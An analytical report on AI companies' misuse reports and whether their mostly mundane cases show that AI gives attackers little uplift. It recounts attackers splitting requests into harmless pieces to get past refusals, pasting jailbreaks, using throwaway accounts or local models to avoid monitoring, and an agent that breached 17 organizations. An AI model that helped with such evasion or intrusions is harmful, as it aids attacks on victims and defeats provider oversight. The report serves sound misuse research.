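# Weak Actors or Weak AI: What Detected Misuse Says About AI Uplift

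## What is a misuse report, and what does "uplift" mean?

A misuse report is an AI company's public account of people who used its models for hacking, fraud, espionage or propaganda, and of what the company did about them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published such reports since February 2024. Its October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, described two propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes misuse reports. In 2024 and 2025, most of the cases involved modest help, such as better text for phishing (deceptive messages that steal passwords or plant malware) and faster debugging of code. This may reflect the limits of the models, or mostly the limits of the people the companies caught.

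A case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) shows why it is hard to tell. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose Chinese-speaking operators were writing phishing emails and working on malware. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities and think tanks. They typically had ChatGPT draft a short, polite email from an invented academic or conference organizer, then asked for a different tone or for the term a local reader would expect. OpenAI concluded that the operators mainly sought "incremental efficiency in existing workflows" and that the model gave them no new offensive capability.

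The investigators also found that the operators discussed the details of encrypting their malware's traffic but then used one simple fixed key. They worked on the wording of their emails but left implausible contact details in the signatures. At least one of them reportedly registered a ChatGPT account with an address that also sent phishing messages. OpenAI judged the development work to be that of a "technically competent but unsophisticated actor". So the model seems to have added little, and the users were perhaps not able to ask for much. A more skilled team might have got far more out of the same model, or only the same polished emails.

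### From use to published case

Cases drop out at every step between the misuse and the report. The provider first has to notice the misuse. Automated classifiers flag some accounts and human investigators find others, but many requests look innocent, such as requests to translate text, fix code, or build a website. OpenAI calls this the gray zone and looks for patterns in an actor's behavior over time, because a single exchange often isn't enough to identify misuse.

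Then someone has to work out what the account was for. This can reveal far more than the original activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with some AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a much larger operation built around a supposed think tank, copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that rated Russia favorably. More often, investigators cannot follow the activity beyond their company's own service. The phishing operators were also looking into automating their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, and OpenAI could not confirm whether they ever did. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers seldom use only one platform and do not always use only one model. Tracing the rest of their activity requires off-platform evidence, meaning evidence of AI use that does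 not come from the provider's own monitoring, such as recovered malware or a seized device.

After a company investigates and bans accounts, it chooses what to publish. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were a subset of the accounts the company investigated and banned in that year, selected because there was enough detail to match each account's behavior to a standard catalog of attack techniques. OpenAI likewise called its 2025 section on users with apparent links to the Chinese government a selection and a "limited snapshot".

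Total bans are far higher. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (*System Trust and Reporting*, January 2026 edition), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, as it reported in July. These totals cover breaches of every kind, so dividing 832 by any of them does not give the share of hackers whose cases became public. The sixteenfold rise within a year also does not mean that misuse rose sixteenfold. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents (models that carry out many-step tasks by running tools themselves), lists Anthropic's ban counts among the figures that reflect how much a company invests in detection. Anthropic's stated grounds for a ban also widened over the period, from breaches of its usage policy alone to include breaches of its terms of service and its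 rules on supported regions. Some bans were mistakes, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of them on appeal in the first half of 2026.

Detected misuse is malicious use that a provider or an outside investigator has found, and only some of it is published. Detection probability is the chance that a given kind of misuser is found. It is surely higher for careless people, and this report takes that as a premise. Someone who reuses an email address and brings the same malware back to the same account for weeks leaves investigators more to find than someone who splits the work across services and asks only unremarkable questions.

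### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift is how much more a given actor achieves with AI than the same actor would achieve with the other tools available. For one actor and one task:

uplift = (result with the model) − (result without the model)

An actor working without the model still has search engines, manuals, ordinary software and whatever help money can buy. When an attacker did use the model, nobody observes what they would have achieved without it, so an investigator reading the chat logs can only guess.

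Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, start from the same idea but measure it as a ratio, U = HAI/H, where HAI is how well people perform with the AI and H is how well they perform alone with conventional tools. A value of 1 means the AI gave no help, and a value of 5 means people performed five times as well with it. If a person could not have done the task at all without the AI, H is zero and the ratio is infinite. They treat that result as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny. Doing a known thing faster or more often is not a novel capability in this sense. OpenAI's verdict that the phishing operators gained "no novel offensive capabilities" therefore rules out infinite uplift, but not a large increase in speed. The description of that increase as "incremental" is an investigator's judgment, made without a measured baseline.

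The same model can give three actors very different uplift, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each actor wants to write convincing phishing emails in Japanese, and we count how many each can produce in a day.

| Actor | Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who knows no Japanese | 1 | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| Criminal group with a hired translator | 20 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
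| State team with native speakers | 50 | 55 | 5 | 1.1 |

The state team gains the least, even though it writes the most emails. An investigator who saw only the finished emails would find all three sets about equally polished and could not work out the values in the table's last two columns.

Which actors gain most from AI can depend on the task. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a January 2024 forecast that looked ahead to 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected novices to gain the most in phishing and related deception, "from a low base", and organized criminals and state teams to gain less. For moving through a network after a break-in, it expected no uplift for novices and minimal uplift for everyone else. For malware and exploits, it expected a moderate gain for novices, a minimal one for organized criminals and moderately capable states, and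 a "realistic possibility" of uplift for the most capable states, which might hold enough malware of their own to train a model on. These were expert judgments, not measurements, but the pattern is plausible. NCSC's May 2025 follow-up, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, kept the same pattern. NCSC expected that only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term, while novices would gain from tools that more skilled criminals sell as a service. Statisticians call it effect modification when the size of an effect depends on who receives the treatment.

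Some harms are all-or-nothing, so counting emails is the wrong way to think about uplift toward them. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno compares the situation to a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is what the actor climbs to reach it: expertise, money, equipment, access, and staff. AI adds rungs to the ladder. The same few rungs may leave a novice far below the gate, get a trained expert through it, and make no difference to a state program that is already through.

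*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects conflicting uses of the word "uplift." Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, count any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) used the word in connection with bad actors carrying out harmful tasks in the real world. Anthropic ties it to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons without defining how to measure it, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human user. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) found the concept too poorly defined to measure easily. It suggests that for an unskilled loner with few resources, the test might be whether the person can finish the procedure with poor reagents and no new equipment,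 but that test would make little sense for a well-funded group.

### Capability, uplift and what investigators see

Discussions of misuse reports often confuse three things: what a model can do, what a given user gains from it, and what investigators see. Vaccaro and colleagues propose experiments that make a similar distinction by testing people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. The AI-alone test measures the model's capability, while comparing people with and without AI measures uplift. A very capable model can give a particular user almost no uplift if the user already has what it offers or never asks for help with the hard part.

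Investigators have to infer uplift from prompts, outputs, account details and sometimes a match with someone else's report on the same group. In another 2025 case, OpenAI watched a Russian-speaking developer refine password-stealing malware over many conversations, but said it could not verify anything that happened off its platform. A long, alarming log may come from someone who could have found it all in public sources, while a short, boring one may record help that saved a competent group a month.

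*The PPOu Framework* (2024), by Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University and Girish Sastry of OpenAI, divides the study of malicious use into three stages. In the first, plausibility, researchers test whether a system can do the harmful thing even once. They usually do this by red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, but a failed attempt proves little because a better prompt or an added tool might have succeeded. In the second, performance, they use benchmarks, experiments and cost models to study how well, reliably and cheaply the system does it, and whether it beats the alternatives. In the third, observed use, they study whether people do it in practice, including who does it, for what purpose and how often.

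One of their examples shows how easily people confuse the stages. In a 2023 exercise, students at MIT got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them, and the result drew attention from policymakers. People read it as evidence of uplift, but it was only evidence that uplift was plausible, because the exercise did not compare the chatbots with a search engine.

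Misuse reports belong to the observed-use stage, which has the advantage over the other stages that nobody has to guess what attackers would want. Such guesses often go wrong. In the 1980s, American officials feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. Still, Goldstein and Sastry name serious limits. Many cases go undetected, so the record is incomplete. If the undetected cases differ systematically from the detected ones, conclusions from the record will also be skewed, a problem called selection bias. How people use today's system may also not predict how they will use the next one, because a group that ignored an earlier model may take up a better one. They raise an ethical limit too, since learning from real misuse means releasing the system first, and the people it might harm may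 have had no say in that. They add that, as of 2024, no third party was verifying that AI companies would catch particular kinds of misuse.

### Two explanations

Actor sophistication is the skill, resources and discipline an actor has before any help from AI.

The weak-AI explanation is that the models of 2024 and 2025 offered attackers little beyond what search engines, manuals and existing tools already provided. A more sophisticated group with the same accounts would have got much the same polished emails and tidier code. The weak-actor explanation is that the models could have helped more, but the people the companies caught lacked the sophistication to use them that way. This explanation requires both that the detected attackers were unsophisticated and that more sophisticated ones would have gained more from the same model. The second condition can fail, as in the example of the Japanese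 emails, where the state team had the least to gain.

Both explanations may be partly true, and the balance may differ from task to task. A model might add almost nothing to anyone's work inside a compromised network, but be able to help more with malware than a group that settles for a fixed encryption key would think to ask.

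## What did the reports of 2024 and 2025 find?

The first two reports came out on February 14, 2024, after a joint investigation by OpenAI and Microsoft. They described five hacking groups with ties to governments, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups mostly used its models to look up public information, translate, find coding errors and do basic coding. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) gave more detail. The Russian group, which Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard and links to military intelligence, asked about satellite communications and radar imaging and wanted help with simple scripts. The Iranian group generated phishing emails, including one that claimed to come from an international development agency. Salmon Typhoon,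 one of the Chinese groups, used the model much like a search engine. When the group's operators asked for code that looked malicious, the model declined.

Microsoft concluded that attackers were using AI as "another productivity tool" and that neither it nor OpenAI had yet seen "particularly novel or unique AI-enabled attack or abuse techniques". Its analysts had started from infrastructure they already linked to known groups and passed their findings to OpenAI. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 attackers at the time, including 160 state groups, and called the five profiles a sample.

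Later that year OpenAI widened its reporting to propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) found that its services had not significantly increased the operations' audiences. The October 2024 report returned to hacking. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) covers a suspected Chinese group that researched vulnerabilities and wrote code with ChatGPT while sending phishing emails to OpenAI employees. A companion case (OpenAI, 2024) describes an Iranian group that debugged Android malware still in development. The group also built a tool for copying Instagram profiles and apparently tested it on a journalist critical of the Iranian government. According to The Washington Times's (2024) summary of OpenAI's findings, the attackers had failed to build original malware or win new viral audiences.

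### Google's survey

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) covered far more groups. It examined how the state-backed hackers and propagandists Google was already tracking had used Gemini, the company's chatbot. It found that hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, with the heaviest use from Iran and China.

| Country | State-backed hacking groups using Gemini | Typical uses |
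|---|---|---|
| Iran | more than 10 | Research on defense organizations and known vulnerabilities, phishing content |
| China | more than 20 | Research on targets, scripting, getting deeper into networks already entered |
| North Korea | 9 | Research on targets, scripting, cover letters for jobs under false identities |
| Russia | 3 | Rewriting public malware in another programming language, adding encryption to code |

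Most of this was mundane. Google's analysts thought the Chinese groups' requests looked like those of an IT administrator troubleshooting or automating routine work. One North Korean group repeatedly asked for code to record from a webcam, and Google guessed that the answers were frustrating them. Users made only half-hearted attempts to get around Gemini's safety rules. They pasted in publicly available jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules), and in one case gave up after a refusal. The propaganda groups, of which the Iranian ones were the most active, wanted translations, catchier headlines and text that read like a native speaker's.

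Google concluded that attackers were "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities". It also credited Gemini's safety measures with withholding content that would have made attackers more capable, so its conclusion applies to the model with those restrictions in place. For skilled attackers, Google compared AI to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, ready-made toolkits that help with break-ins. It said less skilled attackers could use AI to learn and to build tools sooner.

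### The reports of 2025

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, published in February 2025, covered two operations that appeared to originate in China. One involved an apparent surveillance tool, and the other involved anti-American articles in Spanish. The operators seem to have also used, or tried to use, another American lab's models.

Anthropic's first report of the year, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), presented four cases. A political influence business had Claude decide when more than 100 fake social media accounts should like, share or comment on real people's posts. A skilled developer was collecting leaked passwords for security cameras, and a group of recruitment scammers had Claude rewrite their clumsy English. The fourth case was a novice with limited coding skills who progressed from simple scripts to a malware builder with a graphical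 interface. Anthropic concluded that AI could let less sophisticated people work at a level that only more proficient people had reached before. It had not confirmed that the novice's malware, the camera tools or the job scam ever succeeded against anyone. It had also picked the four cases because they illustrated emerging trends, so they were probably more unusual than most of the misuse it saw.

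OpenAI described ten cases in June 2025, four of them probably Chinese in origin. Most involved propaganda, scams or fraudulent job applications. Two were hacking cases, and in both the investigators saw more than usual. In one, a Russian-speaking developer was building malware to hide inside a copy of a popular gaming tool. The developer signed up with temporary email addresses and used each account for one conversation about one improvement before abandoning it. OpenAI's routine detection caught the activity anyway. The error messages and code that the developer pasted in showed OpenAI the live infrastructure behind the attack, and the company hosting the malware took it down. OpenAI judged the malware's capabilities "not particularly novel" and saw no sign that it had spread widely.

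The second case involved accounts linked to two established Chinese groups, Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda. The users modified scripts, configured servers, worked on software to run a fleet of Android phones for social media manipulation, and researched American military communications. OpenAI said it had "unusually broad visibility" into their work but found no evidence that its models had given them anything they could not have obtained from several public sources.

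By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. Much as before, it concluded that attackers were fitting AI into their existing ways of working, and it had found no evidence of new tactics or "novel offensive capabilities". Besides the Chinese-speaking phishing operators, the October report covered two other hacking cases, which show how much of an operation a provider can miss.

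One was the Russian-speaking developer of password-stealing malware. OpenAI connected the accounts to criminal groups because the operators had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for those groups. ChatGPT refused direct requests for malware, so the developer asked for building blocks that were harmless by themselves and probably assembled them elsewhere. Many of the prompts required deep knowledge of Windows. Others were for routine tasks, such as generating passwords in bulk. OpenAI could tell from the repeated work on the same code that the project was ongoing. Although it could not verify what happened off its platform, it concluded that the developer could have found the same help in public sources. That may well be right, but we don't know how many weeks the developer would have needed to find that help and debug the code.

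In the other case, the operators wrote in Korean. Many of the accounts were active only in narrow time windows, and each seemed to have a single job, such as configuring a private network or converting browser extensions. The activity resembled a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security firm Trellix had documented, and it fitted what security researchers know about North Korean hackers, but OpenAI could not confirm who was behind it. OpenAI also found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in the Trellix campaign. It thought the same people might have been using ChatGPT while they prepared their attacks on other services, but nobody could say how much the conversations OpenAI saw had contributed to the attacks Trellix documented.

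### What exactly did the companies claim?

OpenAI's verdict on the two Chinese groups is narrow. It covers only what investigators found about those groups' use of OpenAI's own models. It addresses whether the models gave them capabilities that public sources do not offer, not whether they sped up the groups' work. Microsoft's statement and Google's main finding have much the same limits.

The general claim would be that AI gives attackers little uplift, whoever they are and whether or not anyone has caught them. Few of the companies' statements come close to this. OpenAI came closest in February 2024, when it said its findings showed that its models "offer only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks". The support for this came mainly from tests that OpenAI and outside experts had run on GPT-4, then its leading model, before the five groups came to light. In those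 tests, GPT-4 added little to what attackers could do with public tools that did not use AI. OpenAI said only that the five groups' activities were consistent with these results, so the cases did not contradict the general claim but could hardly have established it. OpenAI made the statement while explaining why it was investing in monitoring state-backed users even though its models were still of limited use to them.

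Google also went somewhat beyond its own cases when it wrote that current models "on their own are unlikely to enable breakthrough capabilities". It said it wanted to bring evidence to a debate it considered mostly theoretical, and it thought people sometimes portrayed AI as more of a game-changer than it yet was. But "no breakthrough" is a weaker claim than "little uplift", and in the same passage Google said AI lets attackers move faster and at higher volume. Fortune (2025) repeated Google's finding, with the warning that it could change as AI developed and hackers gained experience with it.

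Both companies sell the models they were judging, which is a reason to read their reassurances with some care. Still, both were describing current models, and neither said that attackers would keep gaining little from AI. That general claim is mostly a conclusion readers might draw from a long run of modest cases.

### The best case for low uplift

That conclusion rests on more than anecdotes about a few unskilled criminals. Google noted that its findings matched those of its peers, and SC Media made the same comparison with the Microsoft and OpenAI report. The two reports of February 2024 came from one shared investigation, so they should count as one piece of evidence. Google's separate survey, almost a year later, covered a different model and many more groups and reached the same conclusion.

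Microsoft found these users by starting from the infrastructure of known groups, and Google by matching activity on Gemini to groups it was already tracking. Both companies could therefore see what those groups asked for even when the requests looked innocent, and the requests were mostly mundane. If the companies had caught only people whose prompts set off an alarm, they might have found mostly clumsy attackers.

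The groups were also fairly well known. Forest Blizzard overlaps with the group better known as Fancy Bear. Salmon Typhoon had been active for over a decade and had targeted American defense contractors with its own malware. Those caught also included Keyhole Panda, Vixen Panda and hackers working for more than 20 governments, so not everyone caught was an amateur. OpenAI also caught the developer with the disposable accounts, who was careful by most standards.

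There is some evidence about the results of propaganda, because the posts are public and anyone can count the views. A pro-Chinese network that Google calls Dragonbridge began using AI-generated news presenters in 2022 and was still using AI-generated video in 2024. Google found that using AI had not significantly increased engagement from real viewers. In October 2025 OpenAI described a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video scripts and prompts for other companies' video models. Its main account on X had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Some of the operation's videos averaged about 5,100 views on YouTube, but OpenAI saw no sign that they had spread further. Both operations used AI in fairly elaborate ways and gained little. There is no comparable evidence for the hacking cases, because the companies rarely learned whether an attack had worked,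 let alone how it would have gone without AI.

Together, these findings are good evidence that many established state groups used the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 for routine work. Whether the groups could have got more out of the chatbots depends partly on who was using them.

### Who was using the chatbots?

A state-backed hacking group needs translators, system administrators and people who set up servers, as well as people who write exploits. The office work that Google and OpenAI observed may have come from staff who do office work. The label "state-backed" only describes a user's employer, and none of the reports establishes the rank or skill of the person behind an account.

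Some details suggest that the accounts did not always belong to core staff. In June 2025, OpenAI described job fraud that resembled known North Korean schemes. OpenAI distinguished the core operators from probable contractors, who used ChatGPT to fill in applications and to ask when they would be paid. In October, it linked accounts to Chinese government bodies, but thought they belonged to individuals and saw no sign of large-scale institutional adoption.

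Skilled operators also had reasons to take sensitive work elsewhere. Google saw only three Russian groups on Gemini, and most of what they did appeared benign. It could not say why, but suggested that they might be avoiding Western platforms to escape monitoring, and might be using Russian tools or models run on their own machines. Users of the accounts linked to Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda asked ChatGPT for help setting up DeepSeek on their own systems. One user was researching an early form of AI hacking agent, in which a language model reads the results of a network scan, proposes the next command, and repeats the process with the output. If the group later built this agent around its own copy of DeepSeek, OpenAI would have had no way to monitor it.

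Google's survey was also limited to the Gemini web application, where people type requests into a chat window. It did not cover connections made through software, which someone building a model into an automated attack would be more likely to use.

None of this shows that the groups' best hackers were getting remarkable results in private. Those hackers may have tried the same chatbots and found them useless for hard problems, or not tried them at all. The reports show what some people in these organizations did on services they could expect someone to monitor, which is weak evidence about the most the organizations could have done with the models.

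### Cases that fitted the pattern badly

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* described cases in which Claude's help is hard to describe as incremental. In one, a seller in the United Kingdom had been offering ransomware, malware that locks files until the victim pays, on criminal forums since at least January. The packages cost between $400 and $1,200 and included techniques for evading security software. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written the encryption, or fixed it when it failed, without Claude.

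The same report described North Korean workers who had got remote jobs at Western technology companies under false identities. They seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email on their own. In the examples Anthropic reconstructed, they ask how to use Outlook and what a smiley face means. Yet about 80 percent of their use of Claude was consistent with holding down a job, and their employers were apparently satisfied with the work.

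Google and OpenAI had seen what looks like the same scheme earlier in the year. The workers used Gemini to look up salaries and draft cover letters, and ChatGPT to automate their résumés and get help with interview questions and coding assignments. Anthropic saw them using Claude to do the job itself. The comparison shows how much the apparent value of AI to an operation can depend on which part of the work a provider sees. It is not evidence that Claude was the more useful tool, because the models had improved in the meantime and each company may have caught different people.

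Neither explanation fits these cases well. If the models could give little help, someone who could not write ransomware should not have been able to sell it. In the simplest form of the weak-actor explanation, unskilled people get little help from a capable model, but these people appear to have got a great deal.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree partly because they used different baselines. OpenAI asked whether its model had provided anything that public sources did not, while Anthropic asked whether the particular person could have done the work without AI. Ransomware is old and instructions for encrypting files are easy to find, so OpenAI could have examined the British seller and truthfully reported no novel capability, where Anthropic described AI as transforming what the seller could do. Anthropic's question is closer to measuring uplift, but Anthropic did not measure what the seller could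 have done with other help.

The North Korean worker scheme is older than language models, so there is at least some history to compare with. The regime used to train its workers for years at elite universities before sending them out. If people without that training can now do the same jobs, the gain from AI is large, even though the jobs and the fraud have not changed.

The attackers in the two most serious cases in the August report were not obvious beginners. One criminal used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs, to steal data from at least 17 organizations within about a month. Claude scanned for weak points, helped break into networks, chose which data to take, and worked out how much ransom to demand. Anthropic called this person sophisticated in its summary of the report (2025). Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, argued in an interview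 quoted by OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* that one sophisticated person could now do what had perhaps required a team. In the other case, a Chinese attacker used Claude against Vietnamese targets for nine months and appears to have broken into major telecommunications companies. This attacker used Claude in 12 of the 14 categories of attack activity in a standard catalog. Anthropic's investigators found both attackers through ad hoc searches, then built new systems to detect such activity.

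## Why is it unsafe to infer low uplift from mundane cases?

Which cases of misuse are detected depends on how people look for them as well as on what the models can do. Anthropic caught the two most serious attackers among the cases it published in August 2025 through ad hoc searches. Without those searches, the published cases would have been milder, but Claude would have been just as useful to attackers.

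Written out in full, the inference from mundane cases to low uplift has three premises:

1. Most of the misuse that AI companies found and published in 2024 and 2025 was mundane.
2. AI helped the misusers they did not find about as much as it helped the ones they found.
3. If a use of AI looks mundane, the AI added little.

Together, these premises would imply that AI added little for attackers in general. The first is true, apart from cases such as the British ransomware seller. The third is doubtful, because ordinary-looking help can save a lot of time or money. But the main problem is the second premise. The companies' reports offer little support for it, and there are reasons to expect it to be false.

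### What skill does to the evidence

Skill affects which attackers investigators catch (selection) and what attackers achieve with or without AI (confounding). It may also change how much AI helps them (effect modification).

Economists faced a selection problem when they tried to estimate what women could earn, because they had wages only for women with jobs, for whom paid work was worth more than staying at home. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, showed that estimates from such a sample mix up what determines wages with what determines who has a job. If the two are unrelated, leaving out women without jobs only makes the sample smaller. Heckman distinguished selection by the people under study from selection by the researcher, and misuse data has both. A careful attacker may stay off a monitored service, and a company may write up only the accounts it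 knows enough about.

Selection doesn't always distort estimates badly. When Heckman reanalyzed survey data on women aged 30 to 44, he found that selection affected estimates of how much they worked, but he found little evidence that it distorted estimates of their hourly pay.

For hacking in general, some evidence indicates which attacks are missing from the public record. Oppenheimer (2024), in *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity*, studied how long attacks by or against the governments of five allied English-speaking countries took to become public. The delay depended on whether the attacker was a state and on what the attack did. Oppenheimer argues that attacks that never become public probably resemble those that take longest to do so. If so, the missing attacks are least likely to come from non-state actors or to knock systems offline.

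*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) comes closer to AI misuse. It covers 157 malicious "skills" (add-on packages for AI agents) from a collection of 98,380. The researchers found more evasion in skills from more sophisticated attackers. Because they had caught all 157, they could study only evasion that had failed.

An actor's own skill also confounds estimates of uplift. Suppose a skilled crew breaks into ten networks in a month with AI, and a beginner breaks into one. Without AI, the crew would have broken into nine and the beginner none. AI added one break-in for each of them, but anyone who looked only at the results might credit the model with all ten of the crew's. The criminal who used Claude Code against 17 organizations was sophisticated, and might have breached some of them without AI.

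A user's skill can either increase or reduce the gain from AI. In the earlier example of Japanese phishing emails, the novice gained the most. For other tasks, skilled users may gain more because they know what to ask and can tell a working answer from one that only looks plausible. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) found that the requester's sophistication had only a small effect on how models responded. The choice of model, the type of fraud and splitting a request into smaller ones all had larger effects. So users probably don't get much better answers just for sounding skilled. Skilled users may still gain more, though, because splitting up a request well takes skill, and the researchers scored only the answers, not what people could do with them.

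The second premise fails when selection and effect modification occur together, meaning that the attackers who are hardest to catch also gain a different amount from AI. If AI gave everyone the same uplift, a sample of only beginners could still yield the right figure. If skilled and unskilled attackers were equally easy to catch, the sample would contain both in the right proportions.

### Two worlds that look alike

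An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this inference can be. In it, 1,000 people misuse a model, 900 of them unskilled and 100 skilled. The company detects 20% of the unskilled and 1% of the skilled, so on average it finds 180 unskilled misusers and one skilled one. A result counts as serious if it does real damage and the person could not have achieved it without AI. The example also assumes, generously, that investigators recognize a serious result whenever they detect the person behind it.

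In world A, AI leads to serious results for 1% of unskilled misusers and 5% of skilled ones. In world B, the figures are 1% and 60%.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious results, unskilled | 9 | 9 |
| Serious results, skilled | 5 | 60 |
| True total | 14 | 69 |
| Expected number detected | (9 × 0.20) + (5 × 0.01) = 1.85 | (9 × 0.20) + (60 × 0.01) = 2.4 |

World B has almost five times as many serious cases, but the company can expect to detect only about half a case more. In either world, around 179 of its 181 detected cases would be mundane.

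Now suppose the company finds exactly two serious cases. To work out which world this favors, we can use the Poisson model, a standard model for counts of rare, independent events. If the expected number is m, the probability of seeing exactly k is:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

For two cases this gives 0.269 in world A and 0.261 in world B. The finding therefore favors A by about 1.03 to 1. Someone who had thought the two worlds equally likely should now put the probability of A at just under 51%.

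The result changes completely if the company is better at catching skilled people:

| Chance of detecting a skilled misuser | Expected serious cases seen, world A | Expected serious cases seen, world B | How strongly seeing two favors A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.85 | 2.4 | 1.03 to 1 |
| 5% | 2.05 | 4.8 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 7.8 | 21 to 1 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 13.8 | about 2,500 to 1 |

The company has the same two cases in every row. In the top row, they are almost no evidence about which world the company is in. In the bottom row, they are nearly decisive evidence against world B, because a company in that world with a 20% detection rate would expect to see about 14 cases.

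The example omits the fact that serious attacks can draw attention, which supports the original inference. A firm notices when somebody locks its files and demands money, so for crimes like ransomware, the chance of detection may be well above 1% even for skilled attackers. It may not be that high for espionage, because skilled spies keep their victims from noticing. Even when a victim notices an attack, somebody still has to discover that the attacker used AI.

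### When does silence count as evidence?

If a serious case would almost certainly have come to light, the fact that none has is a good reason to think there wasn't one. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, calls this the Probabilistic View, on which absence of evidence counts as evidence of absence when one would strongly expect to find evidence. The common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore too strong as a general rule.

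Finding no serious cases is evidence against them only to the extent that the company would have detected them if they existed. If there are n serious cases and each has a chance d of detection, independently of the others, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − d)^n. World B has 60 serious cases by skilled misusers. With a 1% chance of detecting each case, the company misses all 60 about 55% of the time. With a 20% chance, it misses them all about once in 650,000 times. At 1%, there would have to be about 300 such cases for the company to have a 95% chance of detecting at least one.

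Even if each serious case by a skilled misuser has only a 1% chance of being detected, detecting none is slight evidence of low uplift. That result is about 1.8 times as likely if there are no such cases as it is if there are 60.

For someone who reads only the published reports, d has to be the probability that misuse is detected, recognized as serious, and published. Suppose a company detects one in five skilled misusers, recognizes how serious the misuse was in half of those cases, and publishes a fifth of the cases it recognizes. The public then sees only 2% of the serious cases, although the company detected 20% of them.

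Brewer thinks the Probabilistic View fits badly with the sciences of the deep past, because researchers there argue from the absence of evidence even though they usually don't have a high expectation of finding it. On Brewer's alternative, such an argument is warranted because it provides a scaffold for investigating related, auxiliary hypotheses. Here the obvious auxiliary hypothesis is that the company would have caught a skilled attacker. A run of mundane cases is then a good reason to measure the detection rate, but until someone has done so, it is hard to see how the cases could support much more.

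### What the detected cases rule out

The two-worlds example treats the detection rates as known, and in reality nobody knows them. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, asks what follows from incomplete data with no assumptions at all about the missing part. The starting point is simple arithmetic:

true share = (share among the detected × fraction detected) + (share among the unseen × fraction unseen)

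Suppose the company detects 181 of the 1,000 misusers and finds two serious cases. The first part is 2/181 × 0.181, or 0.2%. The second part is 0.819 times the share of serious cases among the unseen misusers, which could be anything from zero to 100%. The true share of serious cases among all 1,000 misusers could therefore be anywhere from 0.2%, if none of the 819 unseen misusers got serious results, to 82%, if all of them did.

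Even this range assumes that someone knows how many misusers there are. Heckman called a sample censored if the data allow an estimate of the chance that a case is included, and truncated if they don't. Misuse reports are a truncated sample because nobody can count the misusers that companies miss.

Statisticians have long been uneasy about ranges like this. In 1954 Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a worst-case analysis for surveys that some people had not answered, and Cochran later judged the resulting errors too large to be useful. Manski (2026), who recounts this history in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues instead that researchers who find a wide range should accept that they cannot draw as strong a conclusion as they would like. They can narrow the range with assumptions, but the conclusion is then only as believable as those assumptions.

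| Assumption | Possible share of misusers with serious results |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% to 82% |
| Unseen misusers succeed at least as often as detected ones | 1.1% to 82% |
| Detected unskilled misusers are typical of all unskilled misusers | 1.0% to 10.9% |
| Outside evidence shows that there were at most 50 serious cases | 0.2% to 5% |
| Unseen misusers succeed exactly as often as detected ones | 1.1% |

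Suppose we know that 900 of the misusers are unskilled and 100 are skilled, that both serious cases came from the 180 detected unskilled misusers, and that the one detected skilled misuser achieved nothing serious. If the detected unskilled misusers are typical, about ten of the 900 got serious results. Anywhere from zero to 99 of the other skilled misusers could have done so too, which gives the range of 1.0% to 10.9%. Assuming that the detected unskilled misusers are typical is fairly mild and removes most of the uncertainty, but worlds A and B, with true shares of 1.4% and 6.9%, both remain possible.

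The evidence to rule out world B would have to come from outside the company's own monitoring, for instance from a reliable count of victims.

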